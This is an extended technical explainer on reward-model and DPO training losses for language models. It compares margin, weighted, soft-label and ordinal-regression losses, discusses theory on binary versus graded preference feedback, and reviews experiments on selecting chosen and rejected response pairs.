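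The exact gains mattered little. Using the labels themselves as gains, without the exponential formula, lowered the small model's win rate from 64.3 to 63.5 percent. Counting only the top four places in lists of eight lowered it further, to 61.9 percent, slightly below the 62.9 percent for lists of four. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that list length matters more than the number of places counted. The opposite reading seems more natural, because the lists still had eight responses and the win rate fell when the order of the bottom four stopped counting, so that order apparently contained useful information.

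### A search metric and the worst response

NDCG emphasizes the top of a ranking because people read search results from the top and often stop after the first few. A language model generates one response instead of a ranked page, and that response can be the one ranked last in a training list, or something like it, if the model gives it enough probability.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a loss should concentrate on getting the best responses right, because developers judge models by win rates, which depend on how good the generated response is. This is reasonable when the worst response is merely dull, but less convincing when it contains dangerous medical advice, because one such answer may do more harm than many slightly better answers can offset.

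In the running example, swapping A and B lowers NDCG by 0.046 and swapping C and D lowers it by 0.033, so the first pair gets more weight even though the rater scored A and B one point apart and C and D five points apart. NDCG also has no negative gains. With the usual formula, a useless response and a harmful one both have a gain of zero if both get the lowest label, so swapping them does not change NDCG.

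Graded scores reduce this problem. With the rater's scores, LiPO-λ pushes D down almost as hard as it pushes A up (0.080 against 0.085), because D's low score gives its pairs large differences in gain. If the rater had recorded only the ranking, the conversion that Liu and colleagues used for OpenAssistant would give evenly spaced labels of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and the push on A would be about twice the push on D. A developer who plans to use this loss and wants the model to learn to avoid bad responses therefore has good reason to collect scores.

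Another option is to count places from the bottom, so that the discount is steepest between the last two responses. In the example, this would raise the weight of C over D from 0.033 to 0.176, lower that of A over B from 0.046 to 0.009, and leave A over D unchanged. None of these studies tried it. Zhao and colleagues tried three other discounts that still favoured the top. A flatter one scored 63.2 percent and two steeper ones scored 62.8 and 62.5, compared with 64.3 for the usual discount. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so these results are weak evidence about how much emphasis the top should get.

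The comparison between the two sets of seven pairs is more informative. On Mistral-7B, training on the best response against the others beat training on the others against the worst by only about 2 points. These tests could also have missed much of the benefit of learning from the worst response, because Zhao and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. A bad response that the model would produce one time in a hundred when sampled could never appear in such a test. Measuring the risk of these rare responses would require sampling many responses to each prompt and counting the bad ones.

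## Training on scores and degrees of preference

If a rater scores responses A, B, C and D at 9, 8, 7 and 2, the gaps between adjacent responses are one, one and five points. The ranking A, B, C, D omits these gaps. Its Plackett-Luce loss under the current model is 1.59, and it would be the same if the scores had been 9, 4, 3 and 2, with the five-point gap between A and B.

Developers who have recorded the spacing, as scores or as graded preferences, need a loss that uses it.

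### Margins, weights and soft labels

The ordinary pairwise loss is −log σ(g), where g is the reward gap. This formula doesn't use the rater's judgment of how large the difference is. Three simple changes make the loss depend on that size.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, subtracts a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(g − m).

The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Meta also tried smaller margins, from 1 down to 0.

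Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, instead multiply the loss by the strength of the preference:

−m log σ(g).

This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

A soft label replaces the certainty that one response is better with a probability p:

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

The probabilities might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest preference to the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this version to work by Gunter and colleagues.

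The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen (positive numbers) or narrow (negative numbers) the gap in a pair labelled "significantly better", at several sizes of the current gap.

| Current gap | Plain | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

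The margin and the weight look almost interchangeable at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 3 the margin still pushes more than three times as hard as the weight, because the margin shifts the whole curve while the weight only stretches it.

Only the soft label sets a finite target for the reward gap g. Its push is p − σ(g), which for p = 0.95 reaches zero at a gap of log 19, or 2.94. Beyond that point, training pulls the two rewards back together. The target gaps for the weaker labels are 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. With a margin or a weight, a wider gap always lowers the loss as long as every judgment favours the same response, so a margin of 3 does not make training stop at a gap of 3.

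The soft label's pushes are small, but common optimizers rescale gradients, so the relative size of the pushes on different pairs matters more than their absolute size. In the running example, the model puts a gap of 0.69 between A and B and the same gap between C and D, and the plain loss pushes each pair apart by 0.33. Suppose the rater calls A slightly better than B and C significantly better than D. The pushes become 0.58 and 0.91 with margins, 0.33 and 1.00 with weights, and 0.08 and 0.28 with soft labels. Margins therefore distinguish the two pairs least, with a ratio of 1.6 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for weights and 3.4 to 1 for soft labels.

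The choice of loss can even change which response ranks higher. Suppose six of ten raters call B slightly better than C, and the other four call C much better than B. The plain loss puts B ahead by 0.41. Weighting slight preferences by 1 and strong ones by 3 gives B a total of 6 and C a total of 12, which puts C ahead by 0.69. Soft labels average 0.47 for B, so C is just ahead. Margins of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones leave B ahead by 0.40. Whether B or C should rank higher depends on whether a mild majority should outvote a strong minority, and a developer who picks one of these losses decides, perhaps without noticing, which of them prevails.

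### Learning the thresholds

Margins, weights and soft labels all depend on hand-chosen numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the numbers from the labels, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, the rater perceives the reward gap plus some logistic noise and reports the category that the sum falls into. The categories are separated by thresholds, six of them for a seven-level scale that runs from "much worse" through "about the same" to "much better".

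If a category runs from threshold a to threshold b, its probability is

σ(b − g) − σ(a − g),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with their mirror images below zero. At a gap of 1, the model expects "much better" 12 percent of the time, "better" 26 percent, "slightly better" 24 percent and "about the same" 20 percent. In the remaining 18 percent, the rater prefers the other response.

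The push on the gap works out as

σ(a − g) + σ(b − g) − 1,

which is zero when the gap lies halfway between the thresholds. The label "slightly better" therefore has a target gap of 1 and "better" has one of 2.25. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its push never quite disappears. At a gap of 1 it is σ(3 − 1), or 0.88, exactly the push from a margin of 3. A margin loss is thus what ordinal regression prescribes for the strongest label, except that the data determine the margin.

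Graded labels don't completely determine the overall scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training pair in its correct category, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so both grow indefinitely without a constraint. The researchers therefore penalize large thresholds, and the penalty strength they choose helps set the scale of the rewards.

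The paper tests three versions of the loss. The symmetric version assumes that "much better" and "much worse" are equally far from zero, so it learns three thresholds instead of six. The asymmetric version learns all six separately. The all-threshold loss drops the probabilities and adds a penalty of −log σ(distance) for each threshold, where the distance is negative if the gap is on the wrong side of the threshold. A prediction three levels off therefore gets a larger penalty than a prediction one level off.

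### Results on human judgments

The labels in these experiments came from people, unlike most of the training data for listwise losses. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare two responses to each prompt and choose among six degrees of preference, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs where these were too far apart or averaged out to zero, which left 6,766 training pairs. Annotators found it hard to agree on the degree of preference. The raw judgments scored 0.49 on a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect. Dropping the disputed pairs raised the score to 0.88.

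The reward models were trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and evaluated on RewardBench, which uses 2,985 prompts to test whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. One set started from the language model itself, and another from a reward model already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness scores on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Loss | From the language model | From the score predictor |
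|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss scores higher both times, by about the margin of error. The plain loss did better on mathematics and programming (97.9 against 96.0), but the weighted loss did better on safety and on choosing between a good answer and a great one, by enough to offset this.

The score predictor reached 93.0 by itself, slightly more than the weighted loss did without the predictor. Its loss is the squared difference between the reward and the annotator's score. This gives every response a target and makes zero meaningful, so the predictor's rewards mostly stayed between 0 and 4. The rewards of the best pairwise model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

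Scores and graded preferences also complemented each other. In 45.5 percent of pairs with the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one response. This probably explains why training on the scores first and then on the preferences worked better than training on either alone. Converting the scores into preferences would have avoided the second round of annotation, but it gave comparatively poor results in early trials.

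The differences nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4 percent for the plain version, 41.1 with margins and 41.0 with weights, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the starting model's 55.7.

Meta's experience suggests that the benefit also depends on the amount of data. The margin in *Llama 2* mainly improved accuracy on pairs whose responses clearly differed. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

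Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test of the same kind. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
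| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Symmetric ordinal regression had the best average and came first in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. But its lead over the next-best loss was only 1.7 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, and each result comes from a single random seed. On RewardBench, it trailed the soft label by 4 points with one of the models trained on HelpSteer2. The other two ordinal losses did no better than the simple margin, so learning the thresholds isn't an advantage by itself.

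This comparison leaves out the plain loss. Afsharrad and colleagues did compare it with symmetric ordinal regression for one model, and RewardBench errors fell from 433 with the plain loss to 282 with ordinal regression. The average reward gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell much further, from 3.83 to 0.50, and they conclude that the ordinal model is far less confident when it is wrong. Part of that drop may reflect a smaller reward scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the rewards in a narrow range and so probably shrinks the gaps on correctly ordered pairs too. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ordered pairs by its typical gap would show how much of the drop is due to scale.

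A model trained on degrees of preference should also be able to predict them. On held-out HelpSteer3 data, the symmetric version predicted the exact level about 55 percent of the time and came within one level about 85 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 30 and 72.5 percent. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether thresholds could be added after training, by fitting them to existing HelpSteer2 models. Predictions came within one level for 49 percent of pairs with models that had used margins, 37 percent with weights and 48 percent with soft labels.

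In the label distribution that Wang and colleagues report, about 55 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs had an overall preference of "slightly better", "slightly worse" or zero, so always answering "about the same" would come within one level that often. The ordinal model clearly beats that guess, but the added thresholds do worse, perhaps because the researchers fitted them to gaps on pairs that the models had already trained on. With margins, accuracy within one level was 78 percent on the training pairs and 49 percent on new ones. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs might have brought their accuracy closer to the ordinal model's.

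Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label one level up or down at random, which can turn "slightly better" into "about the same" but never reverses a preference. The resulting model scored 84.6 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 percent with the original labels. Replacing half of the labels with random ones, which does reverse preferences, lowered accuracy to 75.7 percent. The exact degree of preference seems to matter very little for deciding which of two responses is better, as long as the direction is right.

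### Turning scores into a target distribution

With scores for a whole list, developers can give the model a target for all the responses at once. InfoNCA, a method that Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

t(i) = e^(score(i)/T) / (the sum of e^(score(k)/T) over the list).

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's own predicted chance that each response is the best:

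−(the sum over the list of t(i) × log [s(i) / (total strength)]).

T is the temperature. For scores of 9, 8, 7 and 2, it makes a large difference.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Target, T = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Target, T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Target, T = 5 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Current model | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

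Training pushes each response's reward by the target probability minus the model's current prediction. At a temperature of 1, this raises A's reward and lowers the other three. At 2, it lowers A slightly, lowers D, and raises B and C, because the model had put A too far ahead of B and C, which were nearly as good. At 5, it raises D, although the rater gave D a 2, because the model currently predicts a 7 percent chance that D is best and the target is 9 percent.

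The loss is lowest when every reward gap equals the score gap divided by the temperature T. At a temperature of 1, the target reward gaps equal the rater's score gaps of 1, 1 and 5. At a temperature of 5, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The temperature sets how many points on the rater's scale equal one unit of reward. With only two responses, the method amounts to training on a soft label, with a probability computed from the scores. At a temperature of 1, scores of 9 and 8 give a probability of 0.73, and scores of 7 and 2 give 0.99.

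With DPO's implicit rewards, the target also depends on β. The language model's target log-odds between two responses, relative to the reference model, are the score gap divided by T × β. With T at 1 and β at 0.5, the target odds of generating A over D are e^14, or about 1.2 million, times the reference model's odds. Doubling β would have the same effect on this target as doubling the temperature.

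Gupta and colleagues object that such a method needs well-calibrated scores. One rater may score four responses 9, 8, 7 and 2, while a more cautious rater with the same opinion scores them 7, 6.5, 6 and 3.5. The cautious rater's scores produce the same target at a temperature of 1 as the other rater's do at a temperature of 2, so no single temperature gives both raters the same target.

Their own method relies less on the exact numbers. It divides each list at its average score and trains the model to give the better group a larger share of the total strength. The average of 9, 8, 7 and 2 is 6.5, so A, B and C form the better group and D is the only response in the other. If the scores had been evenly spaced in the same order, C would have been grouped with D. The spacing therefore affects where the list is divided. A weighted variant also gives more influence to scores far from the average,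 such as D's.

### The case for binary answers

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that, under certain conditions, recording that a response is "much better" rather than just "better" can make the correct order harder to recover, even though it seems to give a developer more information.

- Raters can't declare ties.
- The chance that a rater prefers one item depends only on the gap between the two items' true values, as in Bradley-Terry.
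- The degree that the rater reports has the same distribution for every pair and in both directions.
- The analyst adds up the answers, counting "much better" as 3, "better" as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, with minus signs for the other direction.
- Enough raters judge each pair.

The condition about degrees does most of the work. Xu and colleagues don't state it in these words, but it follows from their formula, which in the Bradley-Terry case amounts to

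P(i preferred to j, at degree k) = σ(gap) × h(k),

where h is the same for every pair. A rater is then just as likely to say "much better" about two near-copies as about a brilliant answer and a useless one. The degree is pure noise, and adding up the graded answers multiplies each vote by a random number.

If B and C have strengths of 4 and 2, two raters in three prefer B. Binary answers of +1 and −1 then average 1/3 with a variance of 8/9, so their signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average divided by the variance, is 0.125. If raters use the three degrees equally often, the graded answers average 2/3 but have a variance of 4.22, which lowers the ratio to 0.105. Graded answers would need about 19 percent more raters to match the binary ones.

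With 51 raters, counting votes wrongly puts C ahead about 0.7 percent of the time, and adding up degrees about 1.2 percent. With 101 raters, the figures are 0.03 and 0.07 percent. Both error rates approach zero as raters are added, but the rate for vote counting falls faster, and Xu and colleagues prove that its ratio to the other rate also approaches zero. With very few raters, adding up degrees can look better, because votes may tie and the theorem counts a tie as a failure.

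The result extends to rankings of many items. In simulations with 10 to 40 items and at least 50 judgments per pair, binary answers gave a more accurate ranking than graded ones in every setting. The penalty for using degrees can grow with the number of levels. If stronger answers are never more common than weaker ones, as in the datasets that Xu and colleagues examined, then in the worst case B and C require 29 percent more raters on a three-level scale and about 2.5 times as many on a ten-level scale.

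This matters for training because a weighted loss computes the same sum. When many raters judge one pair, it favours the response with the larger total, so four strong votes for C can outweigh six mild ones for B. Soft labels also add up numbers, but the numbers are less uneven. If the theorem's conditions hold, both methods will put close pairs in the wrong order more often than the plain loss. Ordinal regression isn't a simple sum, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

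Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings from MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they added up either the rating differences or just their signs, then predicted which film other users would rate higher. The signs predicted better, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. But they scored each prediction only on its direction, which is what adding up signs estimates. A film that most people slightly prefer and a few hate should win by that standard, whether or not it is the better recommendation.

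Evidence from preference data goes against the condition that the degree of preference is unrelated to the gap between the responses. If it were unrelated, raters would agree on which response is better equally often at every degree. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more on clearly different responses than on similar ones, and that the reward model was most accurate on pairs labelled "significantly better". In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93 percent of the pairs with the strongest preferences, although the same annotators supplied both the scores and the preferences. Xu and colleagues checked how common each degree was in three datasets, but not whether the degree depended on the gap.

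Some of the variation in degrees of preference comes from raters' habits rather than from the responses. If a weighted loss counts each "much better" judgment three times, a rater who calls everything "much better" has every judgment counted three times. Giving each rater the same average weight would remove this extra influence.

### The case for graded answers

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) start from a different assumption in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* and reach the opposite conclusion. They give each label a number from 0 to 1 and assume that, for every pair of responses, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first one. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that the average of 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight was one pound off.

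Suppose 80 percent of people prefer B to C. If raters answer 1 for B and 0 for C, the labels average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. Now suppose raters can also answer "the same", which counts as 0.5. If 60 percent answer 1 and 40 percent answer 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. If the scale includes 0.8 and everyone chooses it, the variance is zero. Among labels between 0 and 1 with a given average, binary labels have the highest variance, so graded feedback can't be noisier than binary feedback if the average stays the same.

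Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training with soft labels, for both reward models and DPO. Soft labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a model can fit random noise, and it appears in upper bounds on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. A smaller bound is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a better model. They also prove that both kinds of label lead to the same result with unlimited data. This would fit Meta's finding that the benefit of the margin faded, although training with a margin uses a different loss.

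Their experiments used labels simulated from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which estimated the probability that one response was better than another. The researchers drew binary, three-level and five-level labels that matched this probability on average. For a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7 percent with binary labels, 80.2 with three levels, 81.0 with five and 81.9 with the exact probabilities. For a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 82.4 percent with binary labels to 85.8 with either three or five levels. On data like the training set, all the label types worked about equally well. The gains show that removing noise helps when the assumption holds, but the researchers built that assumption into the labels.

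In another experiment, they kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With three-quarters ties, the smaller model scored 77.5 percent and the larger one 82.4, compared with 76.6 and 83.2 without ties. Replacing three-quarters of the clear preferences with ties therefore made little difference. Training only on ties failed completely, since a model can satisfy them by giving every response the same reward. Judgments of "about the same" are worth keeping if the loss gives them a target reward gap of zero.

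The two theories can't both be true of the same raters. Suppose again that 80 percent prefer B, and that each rater is equally likely to answer "better" or "slightly better". These answers are worth 1 and 0.75 from raters who prefer B, and 0 and 0.25 from those who prefer A. The average label is then 0.725 instead of 0.8, which violates the assumption of Liu, Pan and colleagues. Raters whose choice of degree doesn't depend on the gap can satisfy the assumption only by giving binary answers.

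Real raters may not fit either theory. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the response. But a small difference can be obvious to everyone. If response A is response B with one spelling mistake corrected, nearly all raters will prefer A and call it slightly better, even though under the suggested guideline they should choose the strongest label. Developers who use soft labels have to decide whether the labels record how much better a response is or how many people would prefer it, and write the instructions to match.

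A third line of work suggests that yes-or-no answers can provide some of the information that graded answers do. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, study platforms that ask each user a yes-or-no question about an item, such as whether the experience was good. They prove that asking different users stricter and more lenient questions ranks items better than asking everyone the same one. In the ideal case, where users can tell exactly whether an item passes a threshold, the best thresholds are evenly spaced. With ten ratings per item, ten different questions score 0.91 on their measure of accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A single shared question can't exceed 0.85.

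Yes-or-no questions with several thresholds amount to a graded scale divided among raters, although Shan and colleagues don't compare binary answers with graded ones. Suppose three raters judge the running example, and they say yes to responses that deserve at least 3, 5 and 8 out of ten, respectively. A and B get three yeses, C gets two and D gets none. The totals show that D is far behind, even though each rater answered only yes or no. Real raters can't apply a threshold so precisely. In an earlier experiment that Shan and colleagues describe, 200 people judged short paragraphs with questions such as whether the writing was "Fair" or better, and the questions failed to separate the worst paragraphs. Preference training would therefore need some lenient questions to distinguish a poor answer from a harmful one.

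### Recovering the order and recovering the size

Xu and colleagues judge a method by whether it puts responses in the right order. But DPO and reinforcement learning also depend on how much better one response is than another, and binary answers show this only through disagreement among raters.

The ordinal regression model lets us calculate how much information degrees of preference add. With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a graded answer about two equally good responses carries 1.3 times as much Fisher information as a binary one. An infinitely fine scale would raise this only to 1.33. When the true gap in quality is 3, the ratio is 6.2, because binary raters almost always agree at that distance while graded raters still divide between "better" and "much better".

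Degrees of preference therefore add a lot when only the size of the gap between two responses is uncertain, but little when their order is uncertain too. This fits the experiments, which mostly tested whether the order was right and found small gains. The conclusion assumes that raters share the same thresholds and that they report stronger preferences when the reward gap is larger. Developers can check the second assumption cheaply by having a second person judge a sample of pairs. If second raters agree on which response is better much more often for pairs marked "much better" than for those marked "slightly better", the degrees carry information about the gap. If they agree equally often for both, the plain loss is the safer choice.

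## Choosing pairs when only pairs can be used

Many training systems accept only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so developers with scores for a whole list of responses must decide which two to keep. In the running example, A scored 9, B 8, C 7 and D 2. If A is the chosen response, the rejected one can be B, C or D.

The label on the extreme pair, A and D, is the least likely to be wrong. If the true strengths of the four responses are 8, 4, 2 and 1, a fresh comparison would reverse "A over D" one time in nine, against one time in three for "A over B". The extreme pair also has the largest gap in strength, and the model processes only two responses per prompt. Developers still use this pair for these reasons and because the method is simple. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt, ranked them mainly by a judge model's scores and paired the highest with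 the lowest. It collected no human preferences because its developers lacked the resources.

Pairing the best response with the worst exaggerates reward gaps, but we can't tell from this statistical bias alone which pair trains the best model. The experiments on this question used lists of responses scored by models rather than by people.

### What happens as lists get longer

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pairing the best and worst responses from lists of different lengths. They trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the ArmoRM reward model to score the responses. None of the four models improved steadily as the lists grew longer, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2 percent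 with 5 responses, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues treated the scores for each prompt as normally distributed and picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 models. The best pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached 48.18 percent, about 3 points more than pairing the best and worst of five responses. Pairs with a small gap in score did badly. Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one a single standard deviation above gave 34.63 percent, still above the model's 23.75 percent before this training.

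A further test with 400 samples per prompt shows how the choice of rejected response affects the win rate.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.42 | |

The table is better evidence for avoiding the very lowest response than for Xiao and colleagues' claim that the position two standard deviations below the mean is crucial. When the chosen response is the highest, the three rejected positions from the mean down to two standard deviations below it give win rates within a point of each other, less than the usual sampling error on this test. If the scores are normally distributed, about nine of 400 responses lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the response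 at that position is roughly the ninth-lowest. Using the lowest response as the rejected one instead lowers the win rate by 7 points, while using an average one lowers it by less than 1.

Their practical rule is to take the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They use the lowest of five to approximate the position two standard deviations below the mean. But if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls more than two below only about one time in nine. Reaching an average of two below would take about 27 samples. The support for the rule is therefore experimental, and the rule probably works because the exact position matters so little. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200,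 except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

### Why a very bad response teaches little

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the extreme pair to saturation. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, and they argue that a wide gap leaves DPO almost no gradient. But DPO's gradient depends on the gap between implicit rewards, which start at zero. A wide gap in scores therefore doesn't by itself reduce a pair's initial weight, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

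Saturation can still occur later, once the model can tell a good answer from gibberish. The training curves are consistent with this account, because pairs of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model.

The rarity of a fault probably matters too. Suppose 1 percent of a model's responses have some fault, such as endless repetition, and these responses always get the lowest score. With five samples per prompt, the rejected response will have this fault for about 5 percent of prompts. With 400 samples, it will have it for about 98 percent. Nearly all the pairs would then train the model to avoid something it seldom does, rather than to correct the ordinary weaknesses in its other answers.

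A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes this more precise. Let c(i) be how often response i appears as the chosen response to a prompt and d(i) how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives response i a probability proportional to

q(i) × (c(i)/d(i))^(1/β),

where q(i) is its probability under the reference model. Take β = 1 and suppose that 80 percent of chosen responses are excellent and 20 percent are ordinary. If the rejected responses are 10 percent excellent, 60 percent ordinary and 30 percent broken, training multiplies the odds of an excellent response over an ordinary one by 24. If 98 percent of the rejected responses are broken and the rest are split evenly, it multiplies those odds by only 4. Broken responses disappear in both cases, because they are never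 chosen.

The result is similar in mathematics. In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) had ChatGPT score solutions from −100 to 100. They then ran DPO with correct solutions as the chosen responses and compared four sets of incorrect solutions as the rejected ones. Moderately bad solutions worked better than very bad or nearly correct ones, but training on whole lists beat all four sets. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions to use as rejected responses.

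Very bad responses are still useful when the model actually produces them. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents a set of small models that turn documents into structured text, deliberately kept degenerate outputs among its rejected examples.

### The chosen response matters more

Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the chosen response from that of the rejected one. For each prompt, they collected five responses from several models and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and averaged the results of three runs. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. These are its win rates after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

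| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 |
| Best | Third | 34.2 |
| Best | Second | 33.6 |
| Second | Worst | 30.9 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 3 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by almost 11. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran another test that kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the gap. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses at roughly the same gap raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

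The extreme pair did best here, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. The results probably differ because the lists were different lengths. The worst of five responses is usually a common kind of bad answer, but the worst of 400 may be bad in an unusual way. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, Pan and colleagues found that the extreme pair again came first, by 1.3 points. They cite earlier work by Khaki and colleagues, who found little difference between rejecting the worst response and rejecting a random one.

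Much of the benefit in these experiments may have come from imitation. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the best responses, it reached 35.8 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for the extreme pair. Other models had written many of those responses, so copying them could teach the model something new. A model that trains on its own samples has less to gain from copying them.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about quality. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by an average of 9.35 points over six benchmarks, with similar score gaps within the pairs in both groups. A response that is merely better than the rejected one is therefore a poor target. If the responses in a list scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, pairing the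 best with the worst would teach the model to write answers that deserve a 4. Developers would do better to drop the list or sample new responses.

A scoring method that is good at finding the best response may still build poor pairs, because a pair also depends on which response the method ranks last. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared DPO runs that used the same model, the same prompts and 4,000 pairs each. On a test that allowed 16 samples per problem, the trained models scored 0.758 or 0.596, depending on the ranking method. A ranking rule selected for picking the best single answers led to a score of only 0.571.

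### How wide the gap should be

He and colleagues also found that gaps of 2 or 3 points beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on the benchmark average, and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. They don't report holding the quality of the chosen response constant, so quality could account for part of the difference. When they added their recommendations one at a time to a single recipe, restricting the gap raised the average by only 0.45 points, and requiring a high-scoring chosen response added another 1.36.

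Later evidence also suggests that wide score gaps do little harm. Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several rounds. In each round, they sampled new responses, added one from GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o score them all from 0 to 6. The chosen response always had to score at least 5, but they varied the minimum gap between its score and the rejected response's score.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
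|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1 |

The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, and each comes from a single run, so the peak at 3 could be chance. More strikingly, the strictest filter left about one pair in eighty and did no worse. The chosen responses averaged 5.8 to 6.0 in every row, which fits the view that their quality matters most. The results don't show that narrow gaps are harmless, since a minimum gap of 1 also lets in all the wide ones. *DA-DPO* (2026) tried the opposite filter on models that answer questions about images. Removing the easiest pairs brought no consistent gain, whatever the share removed, and giving those pairs less weight worked better.

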